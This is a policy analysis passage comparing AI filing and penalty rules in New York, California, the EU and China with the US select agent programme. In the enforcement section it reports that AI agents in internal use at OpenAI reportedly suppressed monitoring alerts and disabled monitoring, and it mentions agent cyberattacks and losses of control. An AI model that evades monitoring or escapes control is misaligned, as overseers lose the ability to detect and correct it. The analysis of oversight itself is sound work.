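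In New York, DIGIT can impose the daily penalty after notice and a hearing. Over a full year, it comes to $365,000, plus the company's unpaid share of the office's costs. The National Law Review describes this penalty as separate from the attorney general's penalties, and under the New York State Senate's text it applies on top of any other penalty in the act. A company that stayed unregistered throughout 2027 could therefore owe $1.365 million.

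A company that skipped all four quarterly summaries in a year could owe $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the first violation would carry a $1 million penalty and the other three $3 million each. New York's act doesn't specify whether a violation counts as "subsequent", and so carries the higher penalty, only after a court has ruled on an earlier one. If a prior ruling is required, the New York total also falls to $4 million.

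### The sums for a company with $20 billion in revenue

A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $2.3 million an hour.

| Sanction or cost | Amount | Time needed to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in section 705 of the Defense Production Act | $10,000 | 16 seconds |
| New York's daily penalty for a year | $365,000 | 10 minutes |
| California's maximum per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
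| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| 50,000 rented chips standing idle for 30 days | $72 million | 32 hours |
| EU maximum | $600 million | 11 days |

A month's pause during training would cost the company $2 per hour for each idle chip, the price used earlier. If the company instead had to withhold a finished model that would have raised its revenue by 10 per cent, a month's delay would cost about $167 million. Either delay would cost far more than New York's $3 million penalty, but less than the largest EU fine.

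Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. That is 500 times New York's daily penalty, and two days of the search cost as much as California's maximum fine for one violation.

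New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million. Governor Hochul and lawmakers agreed to lower them when she signed the bill, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) adds that the two sides used California's law as their framework. They probably cut the fines to match California's, since the new maximum for a first violation is the same, but the published reasons concern the revenue threshold, not the fines.

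Even a $30 million penalty would have been only 13 hours' revenue for the company in the table. The reduction matters more for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, whose maximum penalty fell from 6 per cent of annual revenue to 0.6 per cent.

### Gaps in the penalty clauses

Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the New York attorney general's penalty clause covers only large ones. California's penalty clause, section 22757.15 of its Business and Professions Code, has the same limit. The well-funded start-up in the earlier example could therefore conceal a death caused by its model and owe no penalty under either AI law. Both laws also forbid such a company to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but neither sets a penalty for it.

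Other laws might fill this gap. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. New York's attorney general has a general power to sue over repeated or persistent illegality, and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies. But one missed report would probably not count as "repeated", and in either state the start-up could argue that the legislature had deliberately spared small companies.

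New York's daily penalty provision has two drafting errors. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. It also covers only work done "in part" in New York, while the duty to register covers work done there "in whole or in part". A company that did all its work in the state could therefore argue that the penalty doesn't apply to it. A court would probably reject that argument as absurd, but DIGIT should settle both points by rule.

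The state bans on misleading statements cover statements about catastrophic risk, its management, and a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A false date in an incident report fits none of these, though the state could argue that the company failed to report the incident "as required". Knowingly filing a false document with a public office is also a crime in New York.

If a company understated its compute in a notice, the Commission could treat the false notice as a breach of Article 52 of the EU AI Act. The company might argue that the Article 101 clause on incorrect, incomplete or misleading information covers only answers to requests under Article 91, which the same clause mentions, but this would gain it little because the Commission could still rely on Article 52.

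### Honest mistakes

California, like New York, exempts misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that tests a model thoroughly and reports that it gives amateurs no useful help with pathogens has a defence if outsiders later prove this wrong. A company that hadn't run the tests might still have believed the statement in good faith, but the belief would hardly have been reasonable.

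The defence covers only statements, so a company cannot use it if it files nothing because it sincerely but wrongly decides that an event was not a critical safety incident. Nor can a company that underestimates its training compute and fails to register. Both mistakes are still violations, but the attorney general's penalty depends on their severity, so a court could set it very low.

Under both the EU and US federal rules, whether a company can be penalised for a mistake depends on its state of mind. The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which could include forgetting a clear deadline. Federal prosecutors would have had to prove that a company wilfully ignored the BIS survey, so one that misread an ambiguous question would have been safe from prosecution.

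### Who can bring a case

Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties in either state, and only the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101. New York's act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

Private groups can sue under other laws. In November 2026, four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the cyberattacks by AI agents and argues that the companies cannot control their systems. It asks for an injunction because only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property through the unfair practice, which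 could be difficult for advocacy groups.

### How a fault would come to light

A missing registration in New York should be the easiest fault to spot, because the company won't be on DIGIT's published list. Outsiders can also check whether a company has published its framework and transparency reports. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, does this systematically. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard where the group records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations. But outsiders can't compare a published policy with a confidential summary.

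Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a confidential filing broke the rules. If employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents tell the attorney general about a violation of the law, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who knows only how much compute a run has used may fall outside this group, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct to the government.

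The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. In California, Bonta's office asked for tips when it sued OpenAI, the Los Angeles Times reports. Neither state's AI law offers whistleblowers a reward, which is a weakness because an employee with valuable shares in the company has a lot to lose. The EU's whistleblower and complaint tools could also help, and Illinois will have auditors.

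A company may itself be unaware of an incident. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the agents did this deceptively and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, it was a critical safety incident, and a clearer one than the intrusion into Hugging Face. The same behaviour could prevent a company from discovering an incident in time to report it.

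### Deterrence when detection is unlikely

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine therefore deters only if

probability of paying × fine > gain from the offence

Suppose a company fears that an honest filing will lead to a month's pause in training, at a cost of $72 million. If it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $720 million to deter it. The EU maximum of $600 million would be enough if that chance were above 12 per cent. If the company instead feared a delay to a release, which would cost $167 million, the chance would have to be above 28 per cent. The maximums of $1 million in California and $3 million in New York would be too low even if the company were certain to pay.

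Most filings involve much smaller stakes. BIS estimates that the paperwork takes each of 15 companies 333 hours a year. If an hour costs $150, a company saves about $50,000 by not filing. A $1 million fine outweighs that saving if the chance of paying it is above 5 per cent. The state penalties are therefore probably adequate for routine filings but much too small for the rare filing that contains very bad news, which officials most need to see.

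Besides being fined, a company that gets caught may face a lawsuit, lose customers or find regulators less willing to believe it next time. But all these consequences depend on detection. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013), a review of the evidence on ordinary crime, found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of punishment. If companies behave similarly, rewards for whistleblowers or random audits might deter more violations than a higher maximum fine.

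A company that has missed a deadline also needs an incentive to file late rather than not at all. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that authorities should penalize violators who report themselves less than those they catch. Neither state law explicitly reduces the penalty for self-reporting. A court can treat a late filing as less severe than a missing one, but a company that files late can't be sure that it will.

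### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a developer for a false, late or missing filing under any of the four regimes. The best-documented allegations come from The Midas Project and concern OpenAI's compliance with its own frameworks, which SB 53 makes binding.

The first allegation, made in February, concerned OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) said the company was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

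The second allegation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The reports on GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

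OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. This reply is reasonable for cyber offence, where the company gave Astra its highest rating, but weak for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to The Midas Project. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for loss of control, it seems to have broken its promise. If it assigned one without publishing it, the transparency reports may have omitted a required result.

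At California's maximum penalty, three violations would cost $3 million. If each missing tier counted as a separate violation, there would be 12 violations and the maximum would be $12 million. The dispute also shows a drawback of penalising companies for breaking rules they write themselves. A company that promises precise ratings is easier to catch breaking its framework than one that promises to "consider" the risks, so enforcement could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks unless the state also challenges vague ones.

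Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face attack could cost the defendants more than a case under SB 53's penalty clause. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, two defendants would together owe $400,000 in penalties. But Californian courts have sometimes counted each misled customer or each misleading message as a violation, and a million violations would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion per defendant.

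New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January, but Attorney General James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The unit will lead enforcement of the act and give technical advice to the rest of her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It was still recruiting lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Its first case could be simple, since it can find an unregistered company by checking DIGIT's list against the companies thought to have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

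## Select agent registration and release reporting

Laboratories in the United States need a federal certificate before they may hold select agents, and they must report even minor accidents with them immediately. Select agents are dangerous pathogens and toxins listed by the Federal Select Agent Program, such as the Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. The programme has enforced these rules since 2003 under a 2002 law against bioterrorism. It is run jointly by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

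### The list

The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online copy of the main regulation, has 36 entries for threats to human health and eight for threats to both people and animals. The Department of Agriculture keeps separate lists of pathogens that infect only animals or plants. The most dangerous agents are classed as "Tier 1" and need extra security.

The law requires a review of the lists every two years, and APHIS's *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) announced the latest changes to the agricultural lists. Since the end of 2024, the agencies have moved the Nipah virus into Tier 1, where the rules are tighter, and removed from the lists three species of *Brucella*, a bacterium that people can catch from livestock.

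The regulation also sets thresholds for toxins, so a scientist can keep up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, without registering. Anyone can ask the agencies to exempt a weakened strain, much as an AI company can argue to the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk. APHIS refused the one new request it received in 2024, for a weakened African swine fever virus. If someone restores an exempt strain's virulence, the rules apply to it again.

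### Permission to do the work

A laboratory applies for registration on Form 1. It describes its facilities, lists the agents it wants, explains what work it plans to do and where, and names everyone who will have access. Officials then inspect the site to check the answers, and issue a certificate only when the laboratory meets all the requirements.

The certificate covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, for at most three years. FindLaw's *Registration and related security risk assessments* shows that the rules for plant pathogens set the same limit. A laboratory that wants to add an agent or change its research must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, officials approved 960 amendments that year. Of these, 126 added a new research objective and 551 modified an existing one.

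If AI developers had to follow the same rule, each new training run would probably need an amendment. The company in the earlier example, which fixed its plan on 1 February, could not start on 1 May unless officials had agreed by then. New registrations can take far longer than three months. The programme considered 15 applications in 2024 and approved seven, including one from 2019. Two applicants withdrew, and six were still waiting at the end of the year. Applicants may have caused some of the delay themselves, since a laboratory has to be ready for inspection.

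Each laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to make it comply. The official must be on site, inspect every registered room each year, and make sure staff know how to report concerns anonymously to the government. If the official leaves, the laboratory must notify the programme immediately and can continue its work only under a government-approved replacement. New York's disclosure statement also names contact persons, but the state does not vet them or require them to have any authority over safety.

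The FBI checks the records of everyone who needs access to a select agent, and staff need a new approval at least every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year, the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, mostly because of immigration status or a serious conviction. Four appealed unsuccessfully. For Tier 1 agents, the laboratory must also assess the suitability of staff before they start and for as long as they have access.

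Officials carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered. Officials can arrive unannounced. If they find a danger to health or safety, they can suspend all or part of a registration, and the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents concerned. They can also revoke the registration, and the revocation stays in force during an appeal.

The 2002 law set maximum civil penalties of $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and these limits have since risen with inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

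### Reporting thefts, losses and releases

Some of the programme's forms are requests for permission, while others only inform the government of something that has already happened.

| Form | Occasion | Deadline | Must the laboratory wait for approval? | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | New registration | Before it holds the agent | Yes | 7 approved |
| Form 1, amended pages | Change in agents, work or rooms | Before the change | Yes | 960 approved |
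| Form 2 | Transfer or import of an agent | Before the transfer | Yes | 231 approved |
| Form 3 | Theft, loss or release | Immediate notice; full form within seven days | No | 282 reports |
| Form 4 | Agent found in a diagnostic sample | Within seven days; immediate notice for the most dangerous agents | No | 1,484 reports |

A release means an agent has escaped the equipment meant to contain it, or a worker has been exposed to it on the job. A needlestick, a bite from an infected animal or a spill outside a safety cabinet can count, even if nobody falls ill. A loss means the laboratory can't account for an agent, and it must report the loss even if it later finds the material.

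The laboratory must notify the programme as soon as it discovers the problem. For a theft or loss, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, the first notice must identify the agent and strain, the place, and the law enforcement agencies that the laboratory has told or will tell, and estimate the quantity and when the theft or loss occurred. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* confirms that the complete Form 3 is due within seven calendar days of discovery, so the laboratory can send the first notice before it finishes investigating. California, by contrast, gives AI developers 15 days to report most incidents and does not require an earlier notice.

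The reporting duty also applies to unregistered laboratories. Hospitals, for example, may unexpectedly find a select agent in a patient's sample. They don't have to register if they report the find and, in most cases, destroy the sample or send it to a registered laboratory within seven days.

### What the reports led to

In 2024, the programme received nine reports of losses, 273 reports of releases and no reports of thefts. All nine loss reports went to the FBI. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as failing to update the inventory after using or destroying a sample.

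The programme agreed with the laboratories that 42 of the releases carried little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved exposure at work. In 224 of these, the laboratories provided medical services such as monitoring or preventive antibiotics to 945 people in all. According to the programme, nobody became ill and no infection spread.

Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports, and 876 of the 945 people exposed worked in them. A reporting duty limited to registered laboratories would have missed most of the exposures. Staff at unregistered laboratories may handle a sample on an open bench before anyone knows what it contains, whereas staff at registered laboratories know what they are working with.

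Laboratories that reported a release had little reason to fear punishment. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024, and it referred only one laboratory for a possible fine, because of failures in its inventory and records. This is some evidence that a low reporting threshold does not necessarily make organisations hide their mistakes, although the annual report can include only the incidents that laboratories disclosed.

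### Texas A&M

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella* while cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne germs. About two months later, the university learned that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. It reported neither incident at the time. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, learned of them through public-records requests, according to *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

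The university told the CDC about the *Brucella* case only in April 2007, a year after confirming it. University officials said they had not thought they needed to report exposure without illness, but CDC investigators disagreed, according to Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M*.

On 20 April, the CDC ordered the university to stop its work with *Brucella*, and on 30 June it extended the order to all select agents. A CDC spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension before (CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). Inspectors spent five days at the university in July. Under their 21-page report at the end of August, the suspension would stay in place until the university fixed the problems (AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M*, 2007). The inspectors also found that researchers were studying both bacteria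 without the necessary approval, which the university's failure to report had concealed along with the accidents.

In February 2008, Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, the largest penalty for select agent violations up to then. Its new president, Elsa Murano, said she had proposed such a large sum so that research could restart sooner (CIDRAP, *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, 2008). Whitty (2007) had reported in *US Halts Bioweapons Research At Texas A&M After Safety Screw-Ups* that the university faced fines of no more than $750,000.

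After almost eight months of general suspension, the university apparently valued an earlier restart more than the difference. An AI company would probably also fear a long delay more than a fine, but the agencies that receive AI filings have no clear power to delay a training run.

The agencies have removed those *Brucella* species from the list, so a similar infection would no longer be reportable under this programme, although the Q fever exposures still would be.

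### What the reports missed

The Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) can fine laboratories for violations, and it summarises settled cases in *Select Agents and Toxins*. In one, a Missouri company paid $110,000 in 2009 over allegations that it had taken part in three unauthorised transfers. HHS OIG also alleged that the company had sent the CDC documents indicating that two of the transfers had not yet happened, when it already had the agents. If so, the paperwork the CDC received misinformed it about where the agents were. The company denied liability, as did Texas A&M and every other party that settled.

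A register also leaves out agents that nobody has registered. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, an unofficial summary of a government notice, describes the agencies' plan for a new Form 6. Laboratories inside and outside the programme would use it to report unexpected discoveries of unregistered select agents. Until now they have had to use Form 3, which the agencies designed mainly for thefts, losses and releases.

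### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI laws could easily copy the Responsible Official role from the select agent rules by requiring each developer to name someone with the authority to make it comply, rather than just a contact person. Signatories of the EU's code of practice already have to allocate responsibility for risk, but the Commission doesn't approve the people they choose.

The reporting threshold would also transfer fairly well to AI. A laboratory must report a missing vial even if it is later found, but the California and New York laws require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt. An AI agent's escape from its sandbox resembles the release of a pathogen from a safety cabinet, and a similar rule would make every escape reportable. The select agent programme received about 1,770 reports on Forms 3 and 4 in 2024, or seven per working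 day, so a specialised office can handle many reports of small events. Deceptive behaviour by a model would be harder to define than a spill, and officials would need to decide which attempts at deception count.

The programme keeps individual reports confidential but publishes totals. Its *Report to Congress* (2021) cites the legal duty to report the number and nature of thefts, losses and releases every year, and the public annual report also describes what happened to the people exposed. California and New York could publish similar details, although it is harder to keep a handful of AI developers anonymous than 230 organisations.

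Outside scrutiny would transfer less well to AI. The Sunshine Project could request documents about a state university, but the public has no similar right to see a private AI company's internal records.

The largest difference between select agent rules and AI notification rules is that select agent rules rely on a list of dangerous agents. Officials know that anthrax is dangerous before a laboratory orders any, so they can decide in advance how the laboratory must store it. They can't write a similar list of dangerous AI models because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a compute threshold is only a rough substitute for such a list.

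The programme can address some dangers before they arise, because laboratories need approval for certain "restricted experiments", such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug if this could make the disease harder to control. The agencies approved both requests they received in 2024. This approval process is the closest parallel to reviewing a training run in advance, because officials judge a planned experiment before anyone has seen the result. But the rule covers only a few kinds of experiment whose risks scientists already understand. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that no general federal law imposes enforceable laboratory safety rules beyond this programme, so a dangerous experiment with an unlisted organism may not be subject to any such rules.

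Inventories would also help less with AI. A laboratory can count its vials and notice that one is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the originals. When a laboratory gives up its registration, it must prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory, whereas an AI developer would find it very hard to prove that no copy of a model remained.

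The select agent programme is only a partial precedent for AI notification because it is primarily a permission system, with reporting as an additional requirement. Registered laboratories know when they report that officials can inspect them and stop their work. Unregistered laboratories had no certificate to lose, yet they sent most of the release reports, which is the best evidence that reporting can also work without that threat. But a hospital that has unknowingly handled a dangerous sample must report the agent anyway and gains little by hiding the exposure. A company that has invested nearly $300 million in a training run has a much stronger reason to withhold information.

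## China's algorithm and generative AI filings

Companies in China generally need an official filing number before they can offer a generative AI service to the public, but the filing rules do not require them to report training runs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles the filings and examines applications before deciding whether a company may run a public service. By then, the company has usually finished the model.

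### Two filings and a lighter registration

The algorithm filing, the older of the two, comes from rules that took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed or rank search results. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The same phrase appears in earlier internet rules, where it covers services that let people express views or could move them to act together, such as forums, chat groups and short-video apps.

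Under the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service. It submits

- its name, the form of the service and the field of application;
- the type of algorithm;
- a self-assessment report;
- the information that it proposes to publish.

The authority then has 30 working days to issue a number or reject the filing and explain why, according to a summary in Asia Growth Partners' *algorithmic recommendation provisions*. The provider must report any change within 10 working days and deregister within 20 working days if it ends the service.

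In January 2023, China extended this filing to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, speech, images or video. Article 19 of the rules, which the legal database CYRILLA reproduces, also applies to companies that supply the technology. If a company sells a voice generator to an app maker, both may have to file.

The generative AI filing is based on Article 17 of the Interim Measures of August 2023, which requires providers of generative services that can shape opinion to conduct a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing. The article doesn't mention a separate filing for models. The CAC developed that filing when it put the article into practice. Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, explains that a company needs the model filing if it developed or fine-tuned the model or runs its own copy. An app maker that calls somebody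 else's filed model only has to register the app.

| Procedure | Who must complete it | When | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Providers of recommendation or deep-synthesis services that can shape opinion; suppliers of deep-synthesis technology | Within 10 working days after the service starts | Central and provincial CAC offices |
| Generative AI filing | Providers that developed, fine-tuned or host the model | In practice, before launch | Local CAC office, then the central CAC |
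| Application registration | Providers whose app calls a filed model | In practice, before launch | Local CAC office |

### The security assessment in numbers

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out what a company must test before it files. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subject since 1 November 2025 and is available in English as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The two documents use nearly the same figures.

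| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Unusable if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Same |
| Training data, checked by hand | At least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable | Same, for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Training data, checked with software | At least 10% of all the data, of which 98% must be acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
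| List of keywords for filtering | At least 10,000 | Same |
| Bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | Same |
| Model's answers | Three checks (by hand, by keyword, by classifier) on at least 1,000 questions each; 90% acceptable in each | Two checks (by hand, with software) on at least 1,000 questions each; 90% acceptable in each |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500; it must refuse at least 95% | Same |
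| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of 500; it may refuse at most 5% | Same |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.

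A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, but no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so the second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

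For the planned model in the earlier example, with 4 × 10^13 training tokens, the software check would cover at least four trillion tokens. This is substantial work, and the American and EU filings involve nothing similar. The question test is easier to satisfy because the company writes the questions. The national standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. If the final test draws on the same bank, a high score may show only that the model has learned those questions.

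A company can assess itself or hire an outside assessor. For a self-assessment, TC260 requires signatures from the company's legal representative and from the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts. A company that fails a requirement can still submit the report with an explanation and a plan for meeting it.

"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and most of the figures above are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Only the 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent pass rate for answers are in the main text. In a note on its translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers. But a company that needs a filing number has a strong reason to meet the figures anyway.

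### Review and approvals

A company applies through its local CAC office, and the central CAC completes the filing. The average filing time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, after the city began giving applicants individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Some applicants probably wait much longer. The etnet article *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence, the set of AI functions on Apple's devices, completed its filing on 8 July 2026. Its filing number contains the digits 20250616. If they represent the date the process began, 16 June 2025, the process took nearly 13 months.

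| Date | Services filed | Applications registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Calculated from MLex |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Sabio |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025, according to its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), and the year-end totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) puts Beijing's share of the national total at about 30 per cent in January. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes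 that the totals do not count models or companies.

The notice does not give the number of applications that the CAC refused or companies withdrew, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. It records 133 services that completed a filing in September and October, and one change to an existing filing. Developers update their models constantly, so most updates apparently do not lead to an amended filing. The national standard requires a company to repeat its own assessment after an important update, but does not itself require the company to send the result to the CAC.

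### A filing in law, a licence in practice

The government's draft of the Interim Measures would have required every provider of a public generative AI service to apply to the CAC for a security assessment. The final version limits this duty to services that can shape opinion (Library of Congress, 2023). The Library of Congress describes Article 17 as still requiring these providers to apply to the CAC for the assessment, but in CYRILLA's translation they must "conduct security assessments" and then file. Under that wording, the company assesses its own service and the CAC only receives the result.

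Other parts of Chinese law support that reading. Article 23 of the measures, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, separately requires providers to obtain any licence required by other laws or administrative regulations. China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules. Because the Interim Measures are ministerial rules, the filing's legal basis would be open to challenge if it were formally a licence.

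In practice, the generative AI filing works as a licence to offer a service, because a company cannot lawfully launch if the CAC withholds a number. Sabio warns that companies that finish development before filing may find that a foreign model cannot meet the requirements. TC260's 2024 document lets a provider build on another company's foundation model only if that model has a filing. etnet, reporting Apple's filing, expected it to speed up the launch of AI functions on the company's phones in mainland China. The algorithm filing is closer to registration, because the provider can start the service first and file afterwards.

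An applicant's legal rights can depend on whether the process is officially a licence or a filing. A company refused a formal licence has a statutory right to written reasons and can challenge the decision, but a company whose generative AI filing is never completed may have no decision to challenge.

### How the filings differ from Western ones

None of the Chinese procedures depends on training compute. The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a small public chatbot may need a filing even if its training used a tiny fraction of the compute set by the EU or American thresholds. A developer does not need to file a far larger model that only its own staff use, and internal research is usually outside the rules too, according to Sabio. A Chinese company that offers a model only abroad would not have to file it.

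Suppose a Chinese company trained a model from 1 May to 28 August 2027 and released it on 1 December, as in the earlier example. If the review took two months, the company would have to apply by about 1 October. The CAC would learn of the model then, a month after training ended and after two weeks of internal use, whereas the EU's AI Office would have known about an equivalent run since February. But the CAC would have test results two months before release, while the AI Office might not receive its Model Report until the release date. The CAC could also prevent the launch by withholding a filing number.

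The Chinese assessment covers training data and outputs in far more detail than the EU notice or the two state laws. It also includes some security measures, such as separating the computers used for training from those that serve users, and checking the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). But neither technical document requires a company to report its training compute, its planned training runs or the risks of using its models internally. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, officials inspecting a service can demand an explanation of the source, scale and type of its training data. The answer could help them estimate compute, but only once there is a service to inspect.

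Every month or two, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a list of the services that have filed, and apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use. The European Commission, by contrast, has yet to publish its list of models with systemic risk.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CAC has begun to look for missing filings. Its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI started with unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. In Shanghai, platforms had removed more than 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its monthly bulletin that a later national campaign had dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. Both totals include products that broke other rules, so neither measures how many companies failed to file.

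The fines are small, with a maximum of 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) for a missing algorithm filing. Under the Interim Measures, the authorities can impose a heavier sanction by ordering the service suspended if the violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

The CAC has also started to record new kinds of service separately. The filings from September and October include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human interaction, a type of service that has had its own rules since July 2026.

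Incident reporting has become much faster. Under rules of September 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above the lowest level of severity to their provincial CAC office, according to Mondaq. A TC260 guide for generative AI from the same month recommends an immediate report for events such as a large data leak or a serious violation of socialist core values, if one of three conditions applies:

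- the event happens five times within 24 hours;
- it affects more than 10,000 users;
- it may harm society.

New York generally allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but its definition covers deception by a model, which the Chinese guide's examples do not.

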